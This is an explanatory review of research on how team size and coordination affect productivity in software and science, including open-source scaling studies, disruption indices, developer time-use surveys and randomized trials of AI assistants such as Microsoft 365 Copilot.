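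The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) keeps a separate database of projects that companies submit voluntarily. It measures size in function points, which count what the software does for its users rather than its lines of code. ISBSG's *The Impact of Team Size and Software Size on Project Delivery Rate* (2017) used only 1,681 of 5,052 projects, leaving out old projects, extreme outliers and those with poor data.

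Independent analyses of commercial projects give less clear results than QSM's. Lavazza and colleagues looked in the ISBSG data for economies of scale, meaning that larger projects need less effort per function point. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) reports that in most cases Lavazza and colleagues could not establish with statistical confidence whether scale helped or hurt. It helped in projects written in Java and Visual Basic, and hurt only in those written in the older language PL/I. Comstock, Jiang and Davies wrote in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development* that researchers had reached no consensus on how project size, team size and productivity are related. In their own data, doubling the team did not halve the time a project took. This finding is much weaker than QSM's, and every model with a coordination cost would predict it.

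### Two opposite results from open source

Open-source projects avoid some of these problems because they publish every change with its date and author. Researchers can follow one project as its team grows, instead of comparing different projects. Two research groups at ETH Zurich did this and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 software projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the commits (sets of changes saved to the shared code) and the developers who made them in each window. On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers produced 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, the exponent was about 1.5.

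Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer replied in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016). The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope each contribute less as the group grows. Scholtes and his colleagues studied 58 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, each with at least 50 developers over its history. They objected to measuring output by the number of commits, because developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller pieces to avoid conflicts, and instead counted the characters each commit changed. They treated anyone who had committed in the past 295 days as a team member, since people who stay away longer have less than a 10% chance of returning.

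| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, chosen at random | 58, popular and with at least 50 developers |
| Output | Commits in five days | Characters changed in seven days |
| Team | People who committed in the same five days | People who committed in the past 295 days |
| Exponent of total output | About 1.33 | 0.14 |
| Effect of doubling the team | 2.5 times the output | 1.1 times the output |

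Much of the contrast comes from who counts as a team member. Suppose a project has five core developers who each make ten commits a week. Over 295 days, another 45 people each fix one small error, which adds about one commit a week. By the 295-day definition, the team grows from 5 to 50 and output per member falls from 10 commits a week to about 1, although the core developers work as before. Scholtes and colleagues still found that productivity fell when they left out people who had committed only once. But someone who fixes two errors a year lowers the average almost as much as someone who fixes one.

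The five-day definition can also overstate the benefit of adding developers. In a quiet week, two developers might make five commits each. Before a release, four developers might make ten each. Output has quadrupled while the number of active developers has doubled, but the deadline caused both increases, so adding two developers in the quiet week would not have quadrupled output.

Sornette and colleagues proposed that developers stimulate one another, for instance when one person's commit contains an error that someone else fixes. They also offered an explanation that requires no interaction. A few people make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Suppose the share of people who make more than *r* commits falls as 1/*r*^μ. The most productive member of a group of *c* people is then expected to make about *c*^(1/μ) commits, because *c* times the share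 of people above that level equals one. If μ is less than 1, this person makes so many of the commits that the group's total output also grows as *c*^(1/μ), which is *c*^(4/3) when μ = 0.75.

This second mechanism would not help a manager who adds ordinary developers to a team, since the gain depends on finding an exceptional one. It also does not fully explain the Apache result. The researchers estimated μ at 0.92 for that project, which gives an exponent of 1.09, well below the measured 1.5. Some of the difference may come from busy weeks.

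### Testing both methods on the same projects

The dispute continued over which projects to study. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, pointed out that 134 of their 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers, while the other group had left out small projects. They accepted that output stops growing faster than the team once more than 30 to 50 people are active at once. On this view, both results could be correct, because small teams would gain from each new member while large ones would lose.

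To test whether the choice of projects explained the disagreement, Gut and Goldman applied both methods to both sets of projects. The methods disagreed even when applied to the same set. Sornette's method showed output growing faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 large projects, and Scholtes's method gave the opposite result in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample.

Gut and Goldman then found a flaw in each method. They could reproduce Sornette's published exponents only by discarding every 250-day period in which the relationship between team size and output was not significant at the 1% level. Periods in which team size made little difference are the least likely to pass that test, so discarding them raises the average.

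Scholtes's method was sensitive to the beginning of each project. Developers often write code privately and upload it when the project goes public, so a tiny team appears to produce a huge amount in a few days. The table shows the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team, before and after Gut and Goldman adjusted for these problems.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
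|---|---|---|
| Sornette, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette, keeping all periods | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The adjustments brought the methods' results closer together but left a large gap. The definition of the team probably explains much of what remains, although Gut and Goldman did not test it separately. The methods also cover different periods: Sornette's compares busy and quiet weeks within the same 250 days, while Scholtes's compares weeks across a project's whole life. A project may start with three people writing new code quickly and ten years later have a hundred making careful repairs. Output per person would then fall even if coordination took no effort.

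### A broader sample of open-source teams

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers. They found a negative relationship between team size and output per member on all eight of their measures of output, which ranged from commits to the complexity of the code. Roughly 160,000 active projects met their criteria, and 59% of these had only two to four members. To avoid a sample dominated by either small or large teams, they sorted the projects into ten bands by team size and drew a similar number from most bands.

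Gote and colleagues found that doubling a team's size reduced output per member by 22 to 30%, so the larger team would produce 1.4 to 1.6 times as much in total. They controlled for the number of colleagues whose code each developer edited and the share of edits that developers made to others' code. These controls may not be appropriate, because people who do more work will edit more colleagues' code, and having more colleagues is part of being in a larger team.

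Without the controls, output per member fell by 13 to 21% with each doubling of team size, which gives total output an exponent of between 0.66 and 0.80. This range includes the 0.7 and 0.75 that forecasters assume for research, but it does not confirm them, because volunteers' edits to code are a poor stand-in for research progress and Gote and colleagues still counted anyone who had contributed within 42 weeks as a member. Team size by itself also explained at most 11% of the variation in output per member.

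Small teams may be an exception to the general decline. For two of the eight measures, output per member peaked at 7 or 19 people before the researchers added their controls. Gut and Goldman also describe a study by Murić and colleagues of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output in these projects grew faster than team size, although the effect weakened above ten people. In the most productive projects, a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally. These projects resemble Brooks's surgical team, but the result may only mean that projects with an exceptional developer produce more.

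### Staff who join late projects

These studies measure how output varies with team size. Although Gote and colleagues name Brooks's law in their title, none of the studies tests it, because the law is about what happens when people join a late project. Open-source projects are particularly unsuited to testing the law because many have no deadline.

A direct test would need the planned finishing date, the dates on which people joined and an estimate of when the project would have finished without them. That estimate is hard to make because managers usually add people when they already expect trouble. Suppose a company has ten projects on course to finish one month late and ten on course to finish five months late. It adds staff only to the second group, which saves each of those projects a month, so they finish four months late. Someone who compared only how late the two groups finished would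 conclude that adding staff caused three months of delay.

Brooks's law could be tested by comparing equally late projects that did and did not add people, but managers may add people to the projects they know are in deeper trouble than the schedule shows. The comparison would be fairer if a hiring freeze kept some late projects from adding people for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Without such evidence, the case for Brooks's law rests mainly on experience and on simulations like those of Abdel-Hamid and Madnick.

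### Small and large teams in science

Scientific papers make output even harder to measure, because papers can differ enormously in value. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans therefore studied the kind of work teams produce rather than the amount. Their 2019 paper in *Nature*, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, drew on 65 million papers, patents and software products, and found that small teams more often introduced new ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises their results as showing that small teams of three or fewer tended to build on older and less popular work. Wu, Wang and Evans attributed the difference to how much risk small and large groups will tolerate, and recommended that science policy support both.

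Their measure, the disruption index, depends on how later papers cite a piece of work. If later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, it seems to have displaced its predecessors. If they cite both, it seems to have extended them. The formula is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the work itself, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. For example, if *F* is 7, *B* is 3 and *R* is 10, *D* is 0.2. The index runs from −1 for work that only develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that replaces them.

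Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the finding comes largely from the length of reference lists. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a popular methods paper. If two of the seven later papers and 30 unrelated papers also cited the methods paper, *F* would fall to 5, *B* would rise to 5, *R* would rise to 40 and *D* would drop to zero, although the research was the same. Larger teams cite more references on average, so this effect would make their work look less disruptive.

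To correct for this, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. The relationship then reversed, and larger teams scored higher. Larger teams also scored higher on a new index they proposed, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Huang and Xie note that papers that won Nobel Prizes averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

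Within weeks, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the original index in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showing that the new index rates almost any highly cited paper as disruptive. A reference can lower a paper's score below zero only if more than half of the papers citing the paper also cite that reference. If a paper has 5,000 citations, any reference with fewer than 2,500 therefore counts as displaced. Their example is a 1995 paper that reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had created one in rubidium. The work clearly built on the earlier result. The original index gives it −0.55, but the new one gives it +0.61.

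Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references. Papers by teams, especially teams of ten or more, were still more likely than single-author papers to have original scores in the lowest 5%. This comparison addresses the problem of reference lists more directly than deleting references does, but it covers only the low end of the scale. They report that Nobel-winning papers are unusually common at both ends. Large teams could likewise produce more than their share of both strongly developmental and disruptive work, so the comparison does not show that small teams are more disruptive.

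Neither index measures how efficiently a team works. A group of ten might write a more disruptive paper than a group of three and still achieve less per person, or take longer. The dispute matters to a research manager deciding what kind of project to give a small team, but it does not show how much time a larger team would lose to coordination.

### AI and the size of research teams

If AI makes researchers faster, the size of research teams may change. In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), a working paper, the economist Johan Fourie models a laboratory with one leader, whose attention is limited, and members who carry out tasks. In the model, AI makes each unit of work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also takes over tasks that members used to do. The number of members is the amount of work multiplied by the share that people still perform.

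At first the extra work outweighs the tasks lost to AI, so the team grows. In Fourie's benchmark case, an AI system does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. If AI could eventually do every task except the leader's, a laboratory that had automated half of them would have 2.2 times its original membership. Membership would peak at 6.5 times the original when AI did 93% of the tasks, then fall to 2.5 times at 99%. At 100%, only the leader would remain. In fields where more than about 7% of the tasks will always need a person, teams would grow and never shrink.

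These figures depend on a laboratory being able to afford and use 88 times as much work at the peak as before AI, with the price of labour unchanged. In Fourie's model, the members also never need to communicate with one another. Only the leader's attention limits the laboratory, so adding a coordination cost that rose with headcount would probably lower the peak.

Fourie looked for the predicted growth in team size in 36,186 preprints by 2,279 lead researchers. If AI was enlarging teams, the number of authors should have risen faster in computational and theoretical work than in work that involves laboratories or fieldwork. Fourie found no detectable difference through December 2025. The estimate of 0.19 (standard error 0.26) was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction, and too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect either way. A provisional extension to June 2026 gave the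 same result.

Fourie argues that team sizes have not visibly changed because few researchers had adopted the relevant tools. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, 20% used coding agents regularly, and the surge in use had begun only in late December 2025. Since teams form well before their papers appear, Fourie expects no visible change until the second half of 2026 at the earliest. This explanation is reasonable, but the same data are also consistent with AI having no effect on team size. Author counts are also an imperfect measure, because a laboratory can grow by running more projects with the same number of authors on each.

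Fourie's model makes the testable prediction that team size will peak first in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, where almost none of the work is physical. The median forecast for the peak is early 2027 if researchers adopt new AI capabilities immediately, and mid-2028 if adoption and publication take time. If researchers never hand over more than a fixed share of these tasks to AI, somewhere between 80 and 100%, the chance of any peak falls to about 50%. Fourie plans to repeat the analysis in 2030 with records through the end of 2029.

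## Studies of communication, meetings and decisions in technical work

Records of team size and output suggest how much time larger teams lose, but not how their members spend it. Other researchers have studied this directly by following software developers through the day, logging their computer use and asking how long they wait for one another. Almost all of these studies predate coding agents, so they provide a baseline for how technical teams coordinated when people wrote nearly all of the code.

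Stray and Moe (2020), in *Understanding Coordination in Global Software Engineering*, quote a widely used definition of coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Two people's work is dependent if a change to one person's part can force a change to the other's. The number of dependencies, not the number of people, determines how many of the possible links in a team its members need.

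### Who needs to talk to whom

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure, a claim now called Conway's law. He reasoned that if two parts of a system connect, the groups that designed them must have agreed on how, so a map of the system's connections will resemble a map of who talked to whom. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to write a compiler for the programming language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

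Conway's evidence is anecdotal, and he conceded in a note that the argument might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. More usefully, he points out that a manager who divides people into groups has already ruled out some designs, because the people who would have to work them out together no longer talk. The first design is rarely the best, so communication needs change as a team learns.

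If Conway was right, people whose work connects should usually communicate. To check this, Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb introduced socio-technical congruence, which measures what share of the pairs of people who need to coordinate actually do.

Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, calculate the need to coordinate from two tables. One table, *A*, records which files each person changed. The other, *D*, records how often each pair of files changed together in the past. Multiplying them as matrices gives

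*R* = *A* × *D* × *A*ᵀ,

where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped. *R* contains a number for every pair of people, and any number above zero means that they need to coordinate.

Suppose Ana works on the data-loading code, Ben on the model-training code and Chloe on the code that plots the results. The loading and training code have changed together four times, the training and plotting code twice, and the loading and plotting code never.

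| Pair | Need to coordinate | Do they coordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 4 | Yes |
| Ben and Chloe | 2 | No |
| Ana and Chloe | 0 | Yes |

Two pairs need to coordinate and one of them does, so congruence is 1/2. Ana's conversations with Chloe do not count, because their files have never affected each other. If Ana starts editing the training code as well, the number for Ana and Chloe rises from 0 to 2. All three pairs now need to coordinate and two do, so congruence rises to 2/3. If Ana and Chloe had not already been talking, it would have fallen to 1/3. A conversation that seems unnecessary may therefore become useful when the work changes.

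Cataldo and Herbsleb measured congruence in a data storage project with 114 developers and a car software project with 380. They counted two people as coordinating if they were on the same team or, separately, if they worked at the same location. In the storage project, they also counted people who had discussed a change in a chat channel or in the system that tracked requests. On every measure, developers completed changes faster when congruence was higher, after the researchers accounted for the size of the change, the developers' experience and the team's workload. Each measure had a fairly small effect, but together they were the second most important factor in the storage project and the third in the car project, behind experience.

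The chat records are better evidence that two people talked than team membership, which shows only that they could easily have done so. The measure also treats every link as equally important, as *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* points out, so Ana and Ben's four shared changes count no more than Ben and Chloe's two. A later and larger analysis, *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), argues that realistic improvements in congruence would change completion times only slightly compared with major influences such as a request's priority. A manager who wants one change finished sooner would therefore do better to raise its priority than to reorganise the teams.

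Coordination needs also kept changing. In an average month, an engineer on the storage project needed to coordinate with about 27 colleagues, three of them new since the month before, and an engineer on the car project with about 26, five of them new. In both projects, the share of pairs of engineers who needed to coordinate and belonged to the same team fell over time, so a division of labour that suited the original design became less suitable. In the storage project, 18 developers made half of all the changes, and they became quite good at finding the right people through chat and the tracking system, while the other developers did not. Good coordination may have made those 18 people productive, but people who change more of the code also have more chances to learn whom to ask.

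### Why work across sites took longer

Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, measured how long software changes took in two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent. They timed each change from the first edit to the last.

| Department | Everyone at one site | People at two or more sites |
|---|---|---|
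| A (Britain, Germany and India) | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| B (United States and Ireland) | 7 days | 18 days |

In both departments, changes that crossed sites took about 2.5 times as long as single-site changes. Larger or more complicated changes might have been more likely to cross sites, so Herbsleb and Mockus analysed all 2,227 changes in Department A and then repeated the analysis on 4,974 in Department B. Cross-site changes were no larger, but they involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. Once the researchers accounted for the number of people, the size of the change and how many parts of the system it touched, crossing sites made no significant difference to how long a change took.

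Herbsleb and Mockus suggested several reasons why distance brings more people into a software change. A developer who knows the right expert can get a few minutes of advice and then make the change alone. A developer at another site may not know whom to ask, and so recruit several people who each understand part of the problem. Alternatively, the expert may agree to make the change personally, and it then has to wait until the expert has time. Herbsleb and Mockus called these explanations speculative, but they fit the results of their survey, in which employees dealt with 16 people at their own site and five elsewhere in an average week. They also cite earlier research in which engineers with offices just 30 metres apart communicated almost as rarely as engineers many miles apart.

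Difficulty could also explain part of the link between delay and the number of people involved. A change that turns out to be unexpectedly hard takes longer and draws in more people, and counting edits does not fully capture how hard it was. The study is therefore good evidence that delay and the number of people are correlated, but weaker evidence that removing a person would save time. If the explanation about expert advice is right, an AI tool that could answer the same questions would reduce the number of people needed for each change, and so speed up a team in a way that measures of coding speed would not capture.

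### How developers spend their time

The models of team speed need an estimate of how much of the week goes to coordination. Researchers have used diaries, observers, computer logs and surveys to measure it, and each method misses something.

Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, asked 13 developers at AT&T to keep time diaries over a year. The developers spent 40% of their time on their assigned feature, so ten days of work took about 25 days to finish. Most of the other 60% went to more urgent projects, or to a second project while the first was blocked, rather than to coordination.

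Perry and colleagues then watched seven developers for five days each. The observers recorded about 75 minutes a day of unplanned contact with colleagues, which the diaries had largely missed. The diaries recorded time in one-hour blocks, but 68% of the contacts lasted less than five minutes.

Computer logs record short activities well but miss corridor conversations. In *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues recorded every ten seconds which program each of 20 developers was using, and asked them roughly once an hour what they had been doing. Coding took 21% of the developers' time, email 14.5%, and meetings, including informal ones, about 10%. Meetings probably took more time than this, because those that developers forgot to report appeared in the logs as idle time.

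Surveys can cover more people but depend on memory. In Stray and Moe's survey of an engineering software company, developers estimated that they spent 2.4 hours a day in meetings, 1.4 of them unscheduled, and seven hours programming and testing. These add up to 9.4 hours before any email or documentation, so the developers probably overestimated something or counted some conversations as both meetings and programming.

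The most recent figures come from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 484 Microsoft developers, about 8% of those invited. It was conducted in June and July 2024, when developers already had AI assistants but agents were only beginning to be used in production. The respondents spent about 12% of their week on communication and meetings, 11% on writing new code and 5% on reviewing colleagues' code.

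| Study | Method | Time spent on coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Observation of 7 developers | 75 minutes a day of unplanned contact |
| Stray and Moe | Survey of 70 developers | 2.4 hours a day in meetings and unscheduled conversations |
| Meyer and colleagues | Logs and self-reports from 20 developers | 10% in meetings, 14.5% on email |
| Kumar and colleagues | Survey of 484 developers | 12% on communication and meetings, 5% on code review |

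Combining methods does not remove every error. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) describes a log-based measure of focused work. The researchers chose its settings partly because they best matched engineers' diaries, so the measure may miss anything the diaries leave out.

These differences affect how much faster a team could work, assuming each unit of output needs a fixed amount of coordination. If coordination takes 17% of the week, as in Kumar and colleagues' figures for meetings and review, a team whose other work took no time could produce about six times as much. The limit is about four times with Stray and Moe's figures, in which meetings take 2.4 hours of a 9.4-hour day. These limits matter little to a team with a modest individual speedup, but would matter a great deal if its members worked ten times faster.

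The share of time spent on communication also changes over the life of a project. Herbsleb and Mockus describe an eight-month telecommunications project in which meetings and other discussions took about half of people's time in the first month and only about 10% in the last. Design work in particular seemed to require a lot of collaboration. A machine-learning group that redesigns its experiments every few weeks may never reach a phase with so little discussion. An average for software developers could therefore understate the time such a group spends on coordination, unless its members mostly pursue separate ideas.

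### Waiting for decisions

Time-use studies count the hours people spend coordinating. They can miss delays that take little working time, such as a project's week-long wait for a manager to answer one question. The decision cycle includes this waiting. It is the time from when a question needs a group's or manager's decision to when work can proceed on the answer.

A group has to agree on its goals, which tasks come first, who may use shared equipment and when something is ready to release. At Lucent, a board decided which changes to accept, how urgent they were and who should lead each one. A leader who could not get help from colleagues informally had to send the request up through management. At AT&T, developers needed permission to change a colleague's code and had to book time in the test laboratory. On some days when they modified existing code, they dealt with about twice as many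 people as usual, mostly to request permission. According to Perry and colleagues, the developers often knew the technical solution already and needed help putting it into effect.

Herbsleb and Mockus asked 92 Lucent employees how often in the past month they had been held up because they needed information, a discussion or a decision. On average, people reported 2.1 delays involving their own site, lasting 0.9 days, and 1.9 involving another site, lasting 2.4 days. The question did not separate decisions from information, so the answers don't show how long decisions alone took. The times for completing changes don't show this either, because they are measured from the first edit and exclude any wait for the board's approval.

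Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.5 days of delay a month. Someone with nothing else to do during the delays would have 13.5 of the month's 20 working days left to work. If AI made that work three times faster and the delays stayed the same, the month's work would take 11 days, a speedup of 1.8. This estimate is rough and relies on people's memories, and most people have other work to do during delays. At AT&T, most developers had two projects, which Perry and colleagues thought was the organisation's way of dealing with such delays. A second project keeps the person busy but does not bring the answer any sooner, as in the earlier example of a weekly decision meeting.

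Stray and Moe found that people often had to wait because managers were busy. Managers spent 5.5 hours a day in meetings, more than twice as long as developers. Testers in China, whose working day overlapped with Norway's by only two or three hours, wanted more meetings with the managers and developers there. One Norwegian manager admitted that the meetings did not happen as often as the testers wanted. Sometimes the testers assumed the manager would be too busy and did not ask. A survey of waiting times would miss these cases, because the testers would have no wait to report.

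### What happens when teams meet less

Developers tend to think they would get more done with fewer meetings. Most of the 141 developers surveyed for *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018) thought meetings took more time than other interruptions and hurt their performance. For *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 self-reports from Microsoft developers. According to a summary by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, good days had about half an hour more coding and half an hour less collaboration than bad days. Kumar and colleagues found that developers who spent more time communicating than they wanted to rated themselves as slightly less productive.

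These ratings are poor evidence of a team's output. A developer who spends an hour explaining something that saves a colleague three days has helped the team, but may feel that the hour was wasted. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people may hold more meetings on days when something has gone wrong.

In *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), engineers working from home reported spending 8.45% of their time in meetings in one survey and 9.74% in another, compared with 15% in the earlier Microsoft study. The researchers found no effect on productivity from the time spent on each activity. They cautioned that people might have spent as many hours in meetings as before, but within a longer working day. That can explain only part of the gap, because 15% of an eight-hour day is 72 minutes, and the working day would have to exceed 12 hours for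 72 minutes to be 9.74% of it. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) suggests that online meetings may be more efficient. But the comparison is between different people at different companies, and the pandemic changed much more than their meetings.

Teams can also drop scheduled meetings but still have to coordinate in other ways. At the company Stray and Moe studied, a developer in Norway maintained a defined interface so that colleagues in Poland could use the code without regular meetings. This worked less well than planned, and the two sites ended up meeting every week. The developer explained, "We need to talk." Brooks eventually accepted Parnas's argument that clean interfaces reduce the need for communication, but the interface at this company did not eliminate that need.

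In another project, busy developers appointed one coordinator to answer all questions from the testers in China. This reduced interruptions for the developers, but the testers could no longer speak to the people who knew the answers. Measuring only the developers' output might have made the change look successful.

Some substitutions seem to save time. One team had members in Norway, China and the United States, who could never all meet during working hours. Holding two daily meetings took too long, and people got little from recordings of meetings they had missed. The team did best when it combined some other meetings with a program that collected everyone's written updates in a chat channel. Written updates work well for reporting progress, since people can read them when it suits them, but less well for settling disagreements, which may take several rounds of replies.

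To test convincingly whether cutting meetings helps, researchers would randomly assign some teams to meet less often. They would count messages, unscheduled conversations and repeated work as well as hours in meetings, and compare how much usable work each team finished. If they counted only meeting hours, any team that replaced meetings with messages would appear to spend less time coordinating, even if it didn't.

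### The work that coordination saves

Conway thought that coordination appears to make individuals less productive but is the only way to combine their work into a single design. Developers seem to accept part of this. The developers Kumar and colleagues surveyed wanted to spend less time in meetings and more time reviewing code, writing documentation and mentoring new colleagues. These activities also take time from a developer's own work, so they objected to particular kinds of coordination rather than all of it.

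Cataldo and Herbsleb found that software had fewer defects when the people who needed to coordinate belonged to the same team. Their measure of this overlap, congruence, ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 across files in the storage project. The estimated probability that a file would need a repair after release was 18.6% lower at the highest congruence than at the lowest. In the car project, the reduction was only 7.6%, although congruence ranged much more widely, from 0.01 to 0.89. The researchers accounted for the size of each file and its links to other files, but code that one team can handle alone may be simpler in ways they did not measure.

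Preventing a mistake saves time only if the mistake would have taken longer to fix than to prevent. In Perry and colleagues' diary study, developers spent about 20% of their working time redoing work. At that rate, a team of five working 200 hours a week would spend 40 hours on rework. A weekly two-hour meeting of the whole team takes ten working hours, so it would save as much time as it takes if it prevented a quarter of the rework.

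Faster individual work does not necessarily change this balance. If AI made all solo work three times faster, the team could redo each faulty piece in a third of the time, but it would also produce three times as many pieces each week. If the same share were faulty, the team would still spend 40 hours on rework, and the meeting would still have to prevent a quarter of it. The case for the meeting would weaken if AI caught the mistakes first, and strengthen if people using AI understood less of what their colleagues were doing. In research, the meeting could also save computing time, because a group that runs three times as many experiments between meetings can use three times as much computing power on a flawed design before anyone notices.

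## Experiments on people who use AI in teams

Developers who adopt AI early may already work differently from their colleagues, so records of how developers spend their time cannot show what AI changes. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets it. Most have studied one person doing one task, but a few have looked at people who depend on others.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

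Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the company's email, document and video-meeting programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 7,137 workers. Each firm chose the participants, about half of whom received a licence at random. Firms agreed to keep to this assignment for six months. The researchers could see how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote or said.

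Workers assigned a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, which had previously taken them 11.7 hours. This intention-to-treat effect includes the 10% who never used the licence. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

The larger figure, 3.6 hours, assumes that the whole saving came from regular users. The researchers in effect divided the average saving by the extra share of regular users among licensed workers, which their figures imply was about 36 percentage points. If occasional users also saved some time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

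The size of the saving also depends on how the researchers measured email time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a report on the trial when it covered 56 firms, counted only the time people spent reading emails. By that measure, licensed workers saved 12 minutes a week. The later paper counted sessions, which continue until the worker has gone 15 minutes without opening an email. Someone who reads one email for a minute at 10:00 and another for a minute at 10:12 has a session of 13 minutes. If a summary makes the second email unnecessary, reading time falls by one minute and session time by 12. Session time includes writing replies, which reading time does not, but it can also include other work done between emails.

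Workers spent 5.2 hours a week in meetings before the trial, and Copilot did not significantly change this, even though they used it more in the meeting program than in any other. The trial was large enough to detect even a small reduction. The estimate for licensed workers is an increase of five minutes a week, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about one minute to an increase of ten.

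Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. Workers can handle their own email differently, but shortening a meeting requires the agreement of everyone who attends. For the median worker in the study, only about 12% of close colleagues also had access to Copilot. Licensed workers were slightly more likely to arrive late at meetings or leave early, which fits this explanation because they could decide to do so themselves.

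Documents that several colleagues worked on were finished about 42 hours sooner than the usual 12 days when the main editor had an AI license. Documents with a single author were not finished any faster. The result comes from only 1,910 workers, but it suggests that one person with AI can sometimes shorten a shared task without anyone else changing how they work, perhaps because AI makes it easier to keep up with colleagues' edits.

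The other explanation for the meeting result is that teams do more of their work in meetings when meetings improve. If Copilot takes the notes and drafts the follow-up, a team may get through its agenda sooner but then use meetings for things it used to do elsewhere. One customer told the researchers that colleagues used to take turns writing a document but now meet to discuss it and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. In the 56-firm report, meeting time rose significantly at six firms, by 26 minutes a week on average, and fell significantly at about as many others, by 25 minutes. Chance alone would produce about three significant results among 56 firms, so some of these differences are probably real, but selecting the firms with the clearest changes exaggerates the size of the differences.

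In the later paper, the researchers looked for signs that the nature of meetings had changed. They found no change in the time spent in recurring meetings, and large meetings increased mostly in the first month, when many firms were holding Copilot training. They therefore favour the first explanation. But they could not tell from their data whether teams had started to write documents during their usual weekly meetings, so the second explanation remains possible. It would also be better for team speed, since teams would get more done in the same meeting time.

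Email is also a form of coordination, so the trial found that AI reduced one coordination cost. It did not find that people used the time they saved to complete significantly more documents. The version of Copilot in the trial predates today's agents and mainly summarised, searched and drafted on request, so the trial provides little evidence of how much faster individuals can work now. The finding about meetings may stay relevant for longer, because an agent that can write code unattended does not give its user any more power to shorten a meeting with colleagues.

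### AI in place of a colleague

Another way to reduce coordination is to use AI instead of a colleague, which leaves no communication link to maintain. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, each employee spent a day developing a product idea for their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as small teams at the company usually do at this stage.

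Expert judges scored the solutions without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average quality was above that of people working alone without AI, and the share of each group's solutions that ranked in the top 10% overall.

| Condition | Solutions | Quality | In the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
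| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. The AI seems to have supplied some of what the partner would have known. Without AI, researchers working alone proposed more technical solutions than commercial staff did, but with AI this difference disappeared. Senior managers had said it was hard even to find a time when both functions could meet, so working without a partner could save the effort of scheduling as well as the partner's hours.

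Dell'Acqua and colleagues roughly estimated how much of the individual gain from AI came from replacing a colleague. AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 and that of pairs by about 0.15. If the 0.15 reflects help that is equally useful to individuals and pairs, the remaining 0.22, or about 60% of the individual gain, comes from AI doing what a partner would have done. The researchers call this estimate indicative, and it is very uncertain because the gain for pairs was not statistically significant. The share would be 100% if the true gain for pairs were zero, and would fall to zero if that gain were 0.37.

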